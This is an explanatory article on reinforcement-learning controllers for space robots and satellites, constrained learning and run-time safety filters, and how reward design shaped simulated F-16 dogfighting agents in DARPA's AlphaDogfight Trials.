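Astrobee is a cube-shaped NASA robot, about 30 cm on a side, that uses fans to fly around the International Space Station. On 27 May 2025, a team from the US Naval Research Laboratory replaced Astrobee's usual motion controller with a learned policy (Chapin, Stewart and colleagues, 2025, *Autonomous Planning In-space Assembly Reinforcement-learning free-flYer (APIARY) International Space Station Astrobee Testing*). The policy took the robot's speed, rate of turn, and distance and angle from the goal as inputs, and output the force and torque to apply.

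The test lasted about seven minutes and included eight manoeuvres. The robot left its dock, turned 20 degrees each way and moved half a metre, but its first attempt to dock again failed. When the position error passed a set threshold, the on-board software switched to NASA's standard controller, which held the robot in place. A human operator then started a second attempt, which succeeded. The team suspects that the robot had misjudged its position but could not establish the cause.

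The laboratory's press release, *Reinforcement Learning is Making a Buzz in Space* (Winget, 2025), says that the algorithms performed "flawlessly" in a five-minute window. The paper is a better guide because it also reports that the learned policy was less accurate than the standard controller, although the measured undocking still met Astrobee's success criteria.

*Crossing the Sim2Real Gap Between Simulation and Ground Testing to Space Deployment* (Stewart, Chapin and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper, describes the robot's reward. The robot earned more as it neared the goal, by the formula 1 − tanh(error/threshold), and lost points in proportion to the square of its speed. The success threshold for position was 10 cm, so the robot received 24% of the full position reward at 10 cm from the goal, about 4% at 20 cm, and less than 0.01% at half a metre. A robot that started half a metre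 away therefore lost points for moving well before it earned much for getting closer.

That seems likely to encourage standing still, and a policy trained on varied goals from the start reached them in only about 10% of simulated trials. In an undocking test, however, it overshot or undershot the goal rather than simply staying put. Training worked better in 22 levels, which began with a single fixed goal and gradually varied the goal and the robot's mass. The resulting policy, which flew on the station, succeeded in 92% of the same trials.

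### A small satellite with a 15-minute limit

InnoCube is a 4.2 kg satellite built by the University of Würzburg and the Technical University of Berlin. Its learned controller set the torque on three reaction wheels, which turn the satellite by spinning faster or slower. The University of Würzburg's *World Premiere in Space* (2025) dates the first test to 30 October 2025, during a nine-minute pass over a ground station.

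In that test, the satellite took 114 seconds to come within one degree of its target direction on every axis and stayed there for the remaining 276 seconds of data, according to Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *LeLaR*. Later experiments could run without live supervision for up to 15 minutes each. In two of them, the learned controller reached the one-degree band in all 13 manoeuvres, while the satellite's ordinary controller did so in five out of 13. The comparison is uneven because engineers had tuned the ordinary controller for a mission that needed accuracy of only 17 degrees at best. Djebko and colleagues also measured the errors with the satellite's own gyroscopes, so the figures show only how well it turned relative to its starting direction, and there was no outside check.

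The simulator-trained policy coped with faults that its training had not included. The wheels sometimes did not respond to commands for up to 20 seconds after being switched on. In one series of seven manoeuvres, the satellite still settled, but took an average of 66 seconds, compared with 34 in simulation.

The reward strongly encouraged the satellite to move. Leaving aside some smaller penalties, the satellite earned up to 1 point per time step for turning towards the target and up to 21 for being within about a degree of it. It lost between 1 and 2 points per step if it sat still facing the wrong way. Staying still was therefore one of the worst options, and the danger was that the satellite would spin too fast.

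A program called the Safety Cage guarded against that. It capped the wheels at 1,500 revolutions per minute on two axes and 700 on the third, although they could reach 16,400. If the satellite turned faster than 20 degrees per second on any axis, the program would shut off the learned controller and leave the satellite idle until an operator reset it. Idling was safe because InnoCube has solar panels on all its long sides and collects enough power even while tumbling.

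The policy from the first test had trained without a limit on turning speed, so a large turn might have triggered the shutdown. The team trained it further with a penalty for turning faster than 10 degrees per second, well below the cut-off. They also penalised abrupt changes in wheel commands, to stop the policy from exploiting the speed penalty by switching rapidly between extremes. The Safety Cage did not intervene in any of the experiments.

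### Flights in 2026

The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) announced its own flight on 28 July 2026, according to Air Force Materiel Command. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning controlled the pointing of a military satellite. Infobae's *Cómo funciona la IA que controla satélites sin intervención de humanos* (2026) reports that the satellite reached its target orientation within one orbit. It calls this the first time AI had directly controlled an essential spacecraft function, but AI had already done so on InnoCube nine months earlier.

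The flight also carried two safety systems. AFRL describes a "watchdog" that detects when the network is approaching an unverified situation, so that a backup can take over, and "guardrails" that check the satellite's state and the network's commands against fixed limits. Both ran in shadow mode, recording what they would have done without being able to take control. This is an easy way to find out how often a safety system would interrupt a working controller, but it can't show how the satellite would have behaved afterwards.

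SatNews' *Shield AI and Sedaro Validate On-Orbit AI Pilot and Edge Autonomy* (August 2026) reported another test, of an "AI pilot" on a satellite in low Earth orbit. The pilot may not have been trained by reinforcement learning, so the test may not belong in the same series.

### Putting a limit on expected cost

InnoCube's designers discouraged fast spinning with a penalty in the reward, and had to choose its size. Constrained reinforcement learning lets designers state a limit instead. They define a cost, such as 1 for each violation of a safety rule, and keep it separate from the reward. In the notation of Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Evaluating Model-Free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-Critical Tasks*, the agent looks for the policy π that solves

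maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

where J_R is the expected total reward, J_C is the expected total cost and d is the limit. The usual method turns this back into a single score, J_R − λ(J_C − d). The multiplier λ is a penalty per unit of cost that the training program adjusts as it goes. After each round, it adds a step size η times the excess cost:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d))

The penalty rises while the policy breaks the limit and falls while the policy is within it.

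Suppose a spacecraft has to photograph another one. On each run it can inspect from close by, inspect from further away or wait. The table gives invented values for each option, and the last three columns show the reward minus λ times the expected violations. (The term λd is the same for all three options, so it doesn't affect which is best.)

| Option | Reward | Expected violations | λ = 20 | λ = 100 | λ = 225 |
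|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect from close by | 10 | 0.20 | 6.0 | −10.0 | −35.0 |
| Inspect from further away | 4 | 0.02 | 3.6 | 2.0 | −0.5 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a limit of 0.05, the spacecraft can inspect from further away on every run. At 0.01, it can do so on only half of its runs and must wait on the others. At zero, it must always wait, so a designer who chooses that limit because no collision is acceptable will get a spacecraft that never inspects, unless some way of inspecting carries no risk.

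The multiplier can also make the spacecraft wait when the limit itself is reasonable. Suppose λ starts at 0, η is 100, the limit is 0.05 and the spacecraft begins by inspecting from close by. Each round adds 15 to λ. After three rounds, λ is 45 and inspecting from further away has become the best option. But a neural network changes its behaviour gradually. If it takes 15 rounds to respond, λ will have reached 225 and waiting will be the best option.

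λ falls more slowly than it overshoots. A spacecraft that waits has a cost of zero, so λ drops by only η × d per round. In this example that is 5 per round, so λ needs five rounds to get back to 200, where inspecting becomes worthwhile again. With a limit of 0.01, λ would have climbed to 285 and would need 85 rounds. With a limit of zero, λ can never fall because cost cannot be negative, so every violation during training raises the penalty permanently.

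Adam Stooke, Joshua Achiam and Pieter Abbeel addressed the overshoot in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020). They noted that the ordinary rule reacts only to the accumulated excess, which makes cost and penalty swing back and forth. Their version also responds to the current excess and to how fast the cost is rising, so the multiplier can rise early and drop quickly once the policy has changed.

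Zhang and colleagues report another problem with limits near zero. Almost any policy breaks such a limit at some point in an episode of thousands of steps, and it is hard to identify during training which actions were responsible. The agent often fails to improve or keeps breaking the limit.

They instead limit the expected discounted future cost at every state to 0.1, where a violation costs 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, a certain violation 229 steps ahead counts for about 0.1, so a violation further off does not restrict the agent yet. If a racing car can avoid an obstacle by braking 20 steps beforehand, it does not need to slow down earlier. Discounting, which made the rover in the first section passive, here prevents needless caution about distant dangers.

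### Critics that exaggerate danger

An agent needs to estimate how likely an action is to end in failure before it can respect a safety limit. It usually learns to do this by training a second network, called a safety critic. Early in training, the critic has seen few failures and may wrongly rate a dangerous action as safe.

In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2021), Homanga Bharadhwaj and colleagues trained a critic to overestimate the chance that an action would lead to failure, especially when it had little data about that action. The agent draws an action from its policy, and draws again if the critic's estimate is above a threshold. In simulated navigation, pushing and walking tasks, their agents had far fewer serious failures during training than agents trained with earlier methods, and performed the tasks about as well.

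The method relies on the critic becoming less pessimistic as data comes in, but an agent collects no data on actions that the critic always rejects. Bharadhwaj and colleagues analysed this trade-off between safety and improvement and proved that, under their assumptions, learning eventually converges at a rate no slower than usual. This is reassuring for a simulator, where a delay only uses more computing time, but a satellite learning in orbit might run out of fuel or reach the end of its mission before learning reaches that rate.

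Another design uses the critic to switch between two policies. One pursues the task, and the other steers the agent back to safety when the predicted risk gets too high. Zhang and colleagues warn that the recovery policy tends to be too conservative and that the two policies can conflict. The task policy moves the agent toward the boundary of the safe region, the recovery policy turns it back, and the agent gets stuck moving back and forth.

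### How a safety filter checks a thrust command

Constraints and critics influence what a policy learns, but they can't guarantee what it will do on a particular occasion. A safety filter, which aerospace engineers usually call run-time assurance, is a separate program that checks every command just before the machine carries it out. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy* (2025) describes how AFRL's STARS programme on satellite servicing combines run-time assurance with learned control of several satellites. According to an AFRL fact sheet (2024), the filter should reduce hazards and also "allow the autonomy to stay on mission", and the programme's goals involve trade-offs.

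Take an inspecting spacecraft that must stay at least 50 m from its target and fly no faster than 0.5 m/s. It is 60 m away and approaching at 0.3 m/s. Its thrusters can change its speed by at most 0.01 m/s every second, and the policy issues a command every ten seconds. (The example ignores the curvature of the orbit.)

1. The policy asks for full thrust towards the target.
2. The filter predicts the result. After ten seconds the spacecraft would be 56.5 m away and moving at 0.4 m/s, which is within both limits.
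3. The filter then checks whether the spacecraft could still stop in time. Braking from 0.4 m/s takes another 8 m, so it would come to rest at 48.5 m, inside the forbidden zone.
4. The filter therefore rejects the command and sends a safe one to the thrusters.
5. Ten seconds later, the policy issues its next command and the check starts again.

A filter that checked only the next position would have allowed the dangerous command in step 2. The stopping check in step 3 also makes a lasting guarantee possible. *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Thumm, Pelat and Althoff, 2023) explains why, using ground robots. The robot starts in a safe state and makes a move only if the filter has verified a complete emergency stop from the end of that move. If the next check fails, the robot carries out the last stop that passed. By induction, it can always stop safely,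 provided that the filter's model covers everything the robot and the obstacles can do.

There are two common ways to choose the replacement in step 4. The simpler one hands control to a backup controller, which in this example would brake at full power. The other uses the safe command closest to the policy's original command. Here that is about 65% of full thrust towards the target, after which the spacecraft could still stop at exactly 50 m. Both methods keep the spacecraft out of the forbidden zone, but full braking interrupts the inspection, while the closest safe command barely delays it.

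The induction argument depends on a state in which the machine can remain safely for as long as necessary. A robot arm can reach such a state by stopping. Two spacecraft at rest relative to each other will generally start to drift because their orbits differ slightly, so a filter for an inspecting spacecraft needs an alternative to stopping, such as a path that stays clear of the target even with the engines off.

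### Training with and without the filter

Engineers can add a safety filter after training or run it during training as well. A filter that runs during training prevents crashes, but it also keeps the agent from experiencing the consequences of bad commands. If the policy commands full thrust and the filter brakes instead without signalling this to the agent, the agent observes a safe approach, receives a good reward, and may learn to rely on the filter to brake.

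Nathaniel Hamilton, Kyle Dunlap, Taylor Johnson and AFRL's Kerianne Hobbs tested the effects of learning behind a safety filter in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022). An ablation study removes or changes one part of a system at a time to see what difference it makes. The simulated tasks were balancing a pendulum, docking a spacecraft in two dimensions and docking one in three. The docking spacecraft had to stay under a speed limit that was 0.2 m/s at the target and rose by about 0.2 m/s for every 100 m of distance from it.

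They compared five ways of training.

| Filter during training | What the agent learned from |
|---|---|
| Off | The task reward alone |
| Off | The task reward, with a penalty for unsafe behaviour |
| On | The task reward alone |
| On | The task reward, with a penalty whenever the filter intervened |
| On | The task reward, with the filter's action recorded in place of the agent's own |

The researchers repeated the three filtered versions with two learning algorithms and four types of filter, covering both ways of choosing a replacement command. They trained agents from several random starting points so that the results wouldn't depend on one lucky run. They then tested the agents with the filter on and off to see whether the agents had come to depend on it to behave safely.

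Some agents came to depend on the safety filter, more often with the algorithm that learns only from its latest experience than with the one that reuses old data. Training without a filter and penalising unsafe behaviour worked best overall. When training itself had to be safe, the best choice was to run the filter and penalise the agent for triggering it. Hamilton and colleagues concluded that a well-designed reward generally mattered more than safe exploration.

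Spacecraft controllers do nearly all their training in simulators, where crashes do no damage, so a team can let the agent crash until it learns not to, then add the filter for the flight. The InnoCube team did something similar when it trained the policy to stay well below the Safety Cage's limit. An agent's dependence on the filter matters most if the filter might fail or if its backup action stops the mission.

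Counting how often the safety filter intervenes is a simple way to check whether a learned policy depends on it. Bajenaru, Herrmann and colleagues compared a learned policy with a rule-based one for a simulated imaging satellite. The learned policy never triggered the run-time assurance system, against 6.85% for the rule-based policy, and it photographed slightly more targets (34.09 against 33.77 on average). The number of targets matters because a policy could also avoid interventions by doing very little, as a parked rover avoids accidents.

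### Abrupt braking, and ways to avoid it

Critics of safety filters argue that they replace one kind of bad behaviour with another. Thumm and colleagues, who build filters, accept much of this. They note that interventions can cause sudden braking or high torques, which are uncomfortable for people and hard on machinery, and that a robot may need a long time to recover from a full stop. A filter also has to allow for everything an obstacle might do, so the further ahead it predicts, the larger the region it must treat as occupied, like the growing circles around pedestrians in the freezing robot problem.

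The size of that effect depends on how quickly the machine can stop. A filter that checks one short move followed by an emergency stop only has to predict motion up to the end of the stop. For a robot arm this may be a fraction of a second, but the inspecting spacecraft in the example needs 30 seconds to stop from 0.3 m/s. Weak thrusters therefore make a filter more cautious even if its rules stay the same. Thumm and colleagues also found that a filter restricts the robot less when it runs more often than the policy issues commands, because it can let a risky command begin and interrupt it only if the danger remains.

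The obvious remedy is to penalise the agent for each intervention, as Hamilton and colleagues did. In a test by Thumm and colleagues, in which a robot had to reach buttons while avoiding obstacles, a penalty of 0.01 did not change how often the filter intervened. With a penalty of 0.1, the agent learned to put avoiding interventions above everything else and performed much worse at its task. If a useful penalty existed, it lay between these two values.

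They instead proposed checking the policy's whole command before the robot starts to move. If the command might trigger an emergency stop partway through, their program replaces it with a gentler one. One version tries random alternatives until one passes, and uses a neutral command, such as no movement, if none does. The other looks for a reachable point close to the policy's original target. The original filter still runs, so a poor substitute can waste time but can't cause a collision.

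In simulated navigation and a task shared with a human, the combination produced policies that performed well, never violated the safety rules and seldom triggered an emergency stop. This addresses the complaint about abrupt manoeuvres better than the one about over-caution. Zhang and colleagues point out that correcting an unsafe command makes it safe, but not necessarily the best safe command. They suggest first training the policy to respect the limit, so that the filter only has to make small corrections.

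### When doing nothing is the dangerous choice

Most spacecraft have a safe mode, in which they stop their normal work, point their solar panels at the Sun and wait for instructions. This is usually a sound fallback for a satellite in a stable orbit. An Earth-imaging satellite misses some images, but it will often pass over the same places again. InnoCube could idle as long as its operators liked, and Astrobee could hover until somebody told it to try again.

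A flyby probe has only one chance to observe its target up close. On 4 July 2015, ten days before its flyby of Pluto, NASA's New Horizons went into safe mode and lost contact with Earth for over an hour. With radio signals taking about nine hours for the round trip, the team needed until 7 July to resume the planned observations. NASA judged that the lost observations did not affect the mission's main objectives, but a three-day interruption starting a week later would have included the flyby.

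Some spacecraft manoeuvres are hard to repeat. In December 2010 the Japanese probe Akatsuki fired its engine to enter orbit around Venus. A fault ended the burn after less than three minutes of a planned 12, and the probe flew past the planet. It orbited the Sun for five years before it could try again. Engineers therefore often program a spacecraft to continue an orbit insertion or landing despite faults that would put it into safe mode at any other time.

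A safety filter for a learned controller needs to distinguish routine operations from critical manoeuvres such as orbit insertion. If its backup responded to a doubtful command by cutting the thrust during insertion, the manoeuvre would certainly fail. A conventional controller that can finish the burn would be a better backup, even if it uses more fuel. Designers also have to change the filter's limits, since a turning speed that would justify a shutdown during routine operations might be worth tolerating for a few minutes to reach orbit.

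## How Lockheed Martin set the aggression of a simulated dogfighter

A satellite can usually stop and wait for instructions, but an aircraft that hesitates in a dogfight (close-range air combat) gives its opponent time to aim. One that attacks too eagerly may fly into the opponent's fire. In 2019 and 2020, DARPA held a competition called the AlphaDogfight Trials to test whether AI programs could learn to dogfight. The trials prepared for a larger programme that later put AI pilots in real aircraft. Eight teams took part in the trials, ranging from major defence contractors to a four-person firm, according to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020). Each team trained a program to fly a simulated F-16 against another F-16.

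Lockheed Martin's program came second in the AlphaDogfight Trials. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2023) gives each term of the program's reward function, including a number called the aggressiveness factor.

### The rules of the fight

The simulated gun was a cone 2 degrees wide that extended from the aircraft's nose. It did damage whenever the opponent was inside the cone and between 500 and 3,000 feet away (roughly 150 to 900 m). The damage depended on the distance d in feet:

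damage per second = (3,000 − d)/2,500

At a range of 500 feet the damage was 1 per second, at 2,000 feet it was 0.4 and at 2,900 feet it was 0.04. An aircraft lost when its health ran out or it dropped below an altitude of 1,000 feet. If both were still flying after 300 seconds, the fight was a draw.

The simulator rewarded only damage, so rewards were sparse. Lockheed Martin's team therefore used reward shaping, with advice from fighter pilots. Experts, including a former pilot, watched playbacks of the fights, and the team adjusted the rewards until it was satisfied with the behaviour.

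In *AlphaDogfight Trials*, DeMay, White and colleagues (2022), the organisers at Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, warn that reward shaping often encourages unintended behaviour. They add that it can keep an agent from finding the best policy, because the developer has already specified part of the answer. The laboratory's own most advanced agents learned from a graded series of tasks and from fights against earlier versions of themselves.

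### Three policies and a selector

Lockheed Martin's agent had two levels. The lower level held three policies, each of which could fly a whole fight by itself. The policy in charge set the throttle and control surfaces fifty times a second. The upper level was another network, the policy selector, which decided ten times a second which of the three would fly next. The team first trained the three policies, which took up to a month, and then kept them fixed while it trained the selector for up to a week.

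The control-zone policy tries to get behind the opponent, into a position from which the opponent can't dislodge it. The aggressive and conservative shooters try to point the gun at the opponent from any direction. The table gives the approximate size of each reward term per step.

| Reward term | Control-zone policy | The two shooters | Selector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | +1 for pointing at the opponent from behind, −1 when the opponent faces it | none | none |
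| Nose angle | part of the position term | 0 when pointing at the opponent, −1 when pointing away | same as the shooters |
| Opponent in its gun cone | up to 3 | up to nearly 4 (aggressive) or 3 (conservative) | up to 5 |
| In the opponent's sights | down to −3 | down to nearly −4 (aggressive) or −3 (conservative) | down to −5 |
| Flying too low | down to −4 | down to −4 | down to −4 |
| Approach from behind | rewards closing in, penalises getting too close | none | none |

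The position term largely determines whether a policy will attack head-on. Suppose two aircraft fly nose to nose 2,000 feet apart, each in the other's gun cone. At each step, the control-zone policy gains 3 for its own aim, loses 3 for the opponent's and loses 1 more because the opponent is facing it, for a total of −1. For the conservative shooter, the gun terms cancel and almost nothing else applies, so it scores about zero, or above zero if it aims better than its opponent. Pope and colleagues report that both shooters learned to attack from all sides, including head-on.

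The altitude penalty includes a safety margin. It reaches half its full size at 1,300 feet, which is 300 feet above the level at which an aircraft loses. At 1,200 feet, the penalty is almost 4, which cancels the reward for even a very good shot.

The selector also gives more weight to later rewards than the policies it chooses between. All four networks use a discount factor of 0.99, but the policies apply it 50 times a second and the selector only ten times. A reward five seconds away keeps about 8% of its value for a policy and about 60% for the selector. The selector may therefore favour giving up a shot now for a better one five seconds later when a shooter policy would not, and it can then switch to the control-zone policy.

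### The aggressiveness factor

When a policy has the opponent in its gun cone, it receives a reward equal to the aggressiveness factor multiplied by a number that depends on the distance to the opponent. This number is close to 1 over most of the gun's range, but it drops to a half at 1,000 and 2,900 feet and falls towards zero at closer and farther distances.

For the conservative shooter, the aggressiveness factor is 3 at every distance. For the aggressive shooter, between 1,000 and 2,900 feet, it is

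2 × ((2,900 − d)/1,900 + 1)

which falls from 4 at 1,000 feet to 2 at 2,900. The two factors are equal at 1,950 feet. Inside that distance the aggressive shooter earns more for a shot, and outside it the conservative one does.

| Distance | Damage per second in the game | Aggressive shooter's factor | Aggressive shooter's gun reward | Conservative shooter's gun reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 ft | 0.88 | 2.0 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
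| 1,000 ft | 0.80 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 1,200 ft | 0.72 | 3.8 | 3.7 | 2.9 |
| 2,000 ft | 0.40 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| 2,900 ft | 0.04 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

Neither reward closely matches the damage done in the game. A second of good aim does 20 times as much damage at 1,000 feet as at 2,900, but it earns the aggressive shooter only twice as much reward and the conservative shooter the same amount. Even the aggressive shooter had too little incentive to get close, judging by the game's scoring.

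A second aggressiveness factor sets the penalty for being in the opponent's sights. For the aggressive shooter, it falls from 4 at 400 feet to 2 at 4,100, and for the conservative shooter it is again 3 at every distance. The two are equal at 2,250 feet. The aggressive shooter therefore has less reason to dodge distant fire and more reason to dodge close fire. (As printed, two minus signs cancel and would turn this penalty into a reward, but the text clearly describes a penalty.)

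The penalty also covers a larger zone than the gun can hit. It applies when the opponent's nose is within about 2 degrees of the target, at ranges up to around 4,100 feet, while the gun does damage only within 1 degree and 3,000 feet. This gives all three policies a reason to start evading before they take any damage.

### Why "conservative" does not mean passive

The conservative shooter is reluctant to give up a shot. It gets the same reward for a long shot as for a close one, so it has no reason to risk a good firing position by moving closer. Pope and colleagues say it holds on to an offensive position even when it does little damage. They also call it a relatively aggressive evader, because it avoids long-range fire as strongly as close-range fire.

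The conservative shooter still has little reason to stay out of the fight. It loses almost 1 point per step, or 50 points a second, if it flies away from its opponent, whereas the parked rover in the first section scored zero for waiting.

The conservative shooter's record also shows that it attacks. The team tested it alone against complete agents, each with a selector. It beat the most aggressive of them in an average of 28 fights out of 100 and the most defensive in 22. The aggressive shooter did slightly better against the defensive agents (22 wins) than against the aggressive ones (19). Neither shooter was better against every opponent or from every starting position, which is the reason for having a selector.

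### Fights that nobody won

The team built a series of agents with different selectors and policy combinations. Each agent fought 100 episodes against each of three opponents: the first agent in the series, the conservative shooter alone and the aggressive shooter alone. The team ranked the agents by total wins minus losses and entered the top one, agent 9b, in the final event.

Agent 10 is the most useful comparison because its selector received only the two gun terms, while the selectors of 9b, 11a and 11b also received the nose-angle and altitude terms. Pope and colleagues list each agent's wins and losses in 300 fights. The agent neither won nor lost the remaining fights, presumably because time ran out in most of them.

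| Agent | Selector's reward | Won | Lost | Neither | Wins minus losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9b | guns, nose angle, altitude | 191 | 57 | 52 | 134 |
| 10 | guns only | 150 | 59 | 91 | 91 |
| 11a | guns, nose angle, altitude | 179 | 60 | 61 | 119 |
| 11b | guns, nose angle, altitude | 184 | 58 | 58 | 126 |

Agent 10 lost about as often as the others but won less often, so it scored lower. It would have scored as well as them on a test that counted only survival. It probably won less often because its selector received almost no feedback unless one aircraft was pointing nearly straight at the other. The nose-angle term rewards the selector for choosing a policy that turns towards the opponent long before a shot is possible.

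The altitude term probably had little to do with it. Agent 10 lost three fights by flying too low, the same number as 11b, while 9b and 11a lost none that way. All three of agent 10's policies had already learned to avoid the ground, so its selector didn't need its own altitude penalty.

The comparisons with agent 10 both favour the fuller reward, but neither isolates its effect, because the agents also differed in training. Agents 11a and 11b used the same three trained policies as agent 10, but 40% of their training fights began from positions like those in the competition, compared with 25% of agent 10's. The test fights began from similar positions, which may have helped 11a and 11b. Agent 9b trained from the same mix of positions as agent 10, but its control-zone policy had three weeks of training instead of four.

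Differences in training time may also explain part of the gaps of 28 to 43 points between agent 10 and the others. The selectors of 11a, 11b and 9b had trained for three, four and six days respectively, but Pope and colleagues give no figure for agent 10's. Agent 9a, which differed from 9b only in having one day less of training, scored 18 points lower (116 against 134).

Agent 10's extra undecided fights were also spread unevenly across opponents. Against the first agent in the series, it left 27 fights undecided, about the same as 11a (28) and 11b (25). Against the conservative shooter, it left 36 undecided, compared with 18 for 11a and 21 for 11b. Other design choices can also produce stalemates. Agent 3 also left 91 fights undecided, even though its selector had angle and altitude terms, but it had only two policies to choose from and processed past positions differently. In a thesis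 on simulated dogfighting, Greco (2026) likewise found that results became more sensitive to the details of the reward as the simulation became more realistic.

### Breaking off at 800 feet

In the final on 20 August 2020, Lockheed Martin's agent lost 16–4 to an agent from Heron Systems, a small Maryland company. Most fights ended in the first nose-to-nose exchange, often with Heron's aircraft also close to defeat. Pope and colleagues report that Lockheed Martin's agent got its gun on target 7% more often than Heron's, but from further away, so each shot did less damage on average. Inside 800 feet, Lockheed Martin's agent appeared to stop attacking and manoeuvre for the next exchange, while Heron's kept attacking.

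An aircraft that breaks off that early gives up a substantial share of the damage it could do. In a head-on approach at constant speed, an aircraft that keeps its gun on target from 3,000 feet to 500 feet does about 23% of its damage in the last 300 feet.

Pope and colleagues suspect a shortcut they took in training. Fights had often ended almost as soon as someone fired, which gave the shooters little practice at firing or evading, so the team multiplied both aircraft's health by ten. In The War Zone's *Navy F/A-18 Squadron Commander’s Take On AI Repeatedly Beating Real Pilot*, a US Navy commander estimates that a head-on pass gives a pilot around three seconds to use the gun. At a constant closing speed, perfect aim for three seconds would do 1.5 points of damage. If an aircraft normally starts with a health of 1, that is enough to win in a single pass. With a health of 10, winning would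 take seven such passes, so an agent trained under those conditions should learn to position itself for the next one.

The team had also left the opponent's health out of both the agent's observations and its reward, so the agent could not tell when its opponent was nearly beaten. Pope and colleagues acknowledge that they inadvertently trained it to give away near victories.

The reward formula suggests another cause. At 800 feet, the aggressive shooter's reward for having its gun on target has fallen to 0.04, but its penalty for being in the opponent's sights is still about 3.8. The selector's reward and penalty are similarly unbalanced, at 0.09 and 5. When the two aircraft face each other at that distance, turning away scores much better than continuing to fire, even though the gun is doing close to its maximum damage. The team could have tested this by extending the gun reward down to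 500 feet and changing nothing else.

Shaping by experts still produced a good agent overall. It placed second out of eight, and when it survived the first exchange, it could usually gain and keep an advantageous position. Pope and colleagues suggest that it might suit real missions in which self-preservation matters most and nose-to-nose attacks are not feasible, which is plausible but was not tested in the competition.

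### Heron Systems' head-on attacks

Heron's agent usually turned straight towards its opponent and fired. It veered away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Round One* (2020). Against the other teams' programs, it scored 213 kills and was destroyed 16 times.

Ben Bell, who led Heron's machine learning work, said the agent gave equal weight to damaging the opponent and to limiting its own risk. It would attack if it had a 51% chance of a kill as it approached a head-on pass (Sandboxx News' *AI Wins Flawless Victory Against Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Dogfight*). This is the break-even rule from the rover example, with the penalty for failure equal to the reward for success. If the penalty for being shot down were twice the reward for a kill, the agent would need a 67% chance of a kill to attack, or a 75% chance if the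 penalty were three times the reward. Bell said Heron could adjust the agent to put more weight on its own safety, which might make pilots more comfortable with it.

Lockheed Martin's gun terms were also roughly balanced, so equal weighting alone can't explain why Heron won. Bell credited his agent's precision and said it won many exchanges because the nose of Lockheed Martin's aircraft was off by one degree. In a question-and-answer session after the match, reported by Tech Monitor, he added that the final agent had trained against 102 others with different flight patterns and reward structures. The two programs differed in so many ways that it is hard to say how much of the 16–4 result came from Heron's greater willingness to press a head-on attack.

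Both agents then beat human pilots 5–0. Lockheed Martin's agent faced a graduate of the US Air Force's F-16 Weapons Instructor Course and won with shots from ahead and from the side and by exploiting the pilot's mistakes. Heron's opponent, call sign Banger, had graduated from the same course and had more than 2,000 hours in the F-16. DeMay and colleagues report that Heron's agent won with quick kills as the aircraft met. Banger survived these early passes only in the fifth fight, when he used sharp turns to prolong the engagement before losing. The Navy commander counted 15 valid uses of the gun by Heron's agent and none by the pilot.

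### Pilots' objections and the organisers' reply

Several of the rules made head-on attacks more attractive than they would be in a real aircraft. The simulator gave each agent the exact position, speed and orientation of both aircraft, with no sensor noise, and updated them 50 times a second. An agent could therefore keep a fast-approaching target inside a one-degree cone. Justin Mock, a fighter pilot who co-hosted the broadcast, told viewers that nobody has such perfect information in combat (Aviation Today, 2020).

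The gun was also easier to use than a real one, because the cone did damage whenever it touched the opponent, with no trigger to pull (The Aviationist's *Let’s Forget The Hype And Talk About The AI vs Human Pilot* (2020)). The Navy commander points out that a real pilot has to judge the target's range, its plane of motion and how far ahead of it to aim, while avoiding a collision. He thinks a head-on gunshot is unlikely to hit.

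Pilots also rarely practise this attack. Air Force training rules forbid passing within 500 feet of another aircraft or firing at it from nearly head-on, and the Navy bans forward gunshots in training. These rules prevent collisions, but the 500-foot rule also matters in combat, because a pilot who destroys an enemy at very close range may fly into the debris. C. W. Lemoine, a former F-16 pilot, noted that Banger mostly followed the standard plan of manoeuvring for a shot from behind and did not take head-on shots even when he could. The match therefore compared an agent trained for the simulation with a pilot who had formed his habits under different rules.

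The same habits may have held back some of the AI teams. The Georgia Tech Research Institute, which finished sixth, had interviewed fighter pilots and learned that getting behind the opponent and staying there was critical (GTRI, 2020), but Heron won with a different approach. Designers who follow such expert advice can build a training rule into a reward function even when the game has no such rule.

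Missy Cummings, a former Navy pilot who directed a laboratory on humans and autonomy at Duke University, called the match "totally AI theater" in FedScoop's *AI beat a fighter pilot in a simulated dogfight*. She suspected DARPA chose dogfighting because it was cool and relatively easy to program, but she thought such development work was important and hoped for much harder tests.

Colonel Dan Javorsek, who ran the programme for DARPA, acknowledged that the agents routinely broke the training rules, violating the 500-foot limit and the limit on head-on shots. He called this "exactly what we want", because it showed tactics that the Air Force does not accept from human pilots. Verdict reported that he also said after the event that Heron's agent might have gained its advantage from some "weird digital artefact" of the simulation. DeMay and colleagues likewise list perfect information among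 the contest's unrealistic features.

Javorsek's answer is reasonable for a research competition. Near-collisions do no damage in a simulator and the organisers accepted them, so the agents were not reckless by the organisers' standards. The objections are reasons not to treat the 5–0 scores as evidence that either agent could beat a pilot in the air. A real aircraft would have to find its opponent with imperfect sensors and might not survive a pass at 100 feet.

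The acceptable level of risk also depends on the aircraft. The Aviationist observes that a cheap drone could take chances that a crewed fighter could not. But an enemy who recovered a downed drone might be able to extract and study its software, which would make the loss of even a cheap drone serious. Its designers might then want a higher penalty for being shot down, and by the break-even rule the drone would attack head-on less often.

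## Learned pilots in real fighter aircraft

The agents in the AlphaDogfight Trials flew only in simulation, so they could not damage anything. DARPA's larger programme, Air Combat Evolution (ACE), later gave learned pilots control of the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 that can imitate the handling of other aircraft. Human pilots sat in the cockpit throughout.

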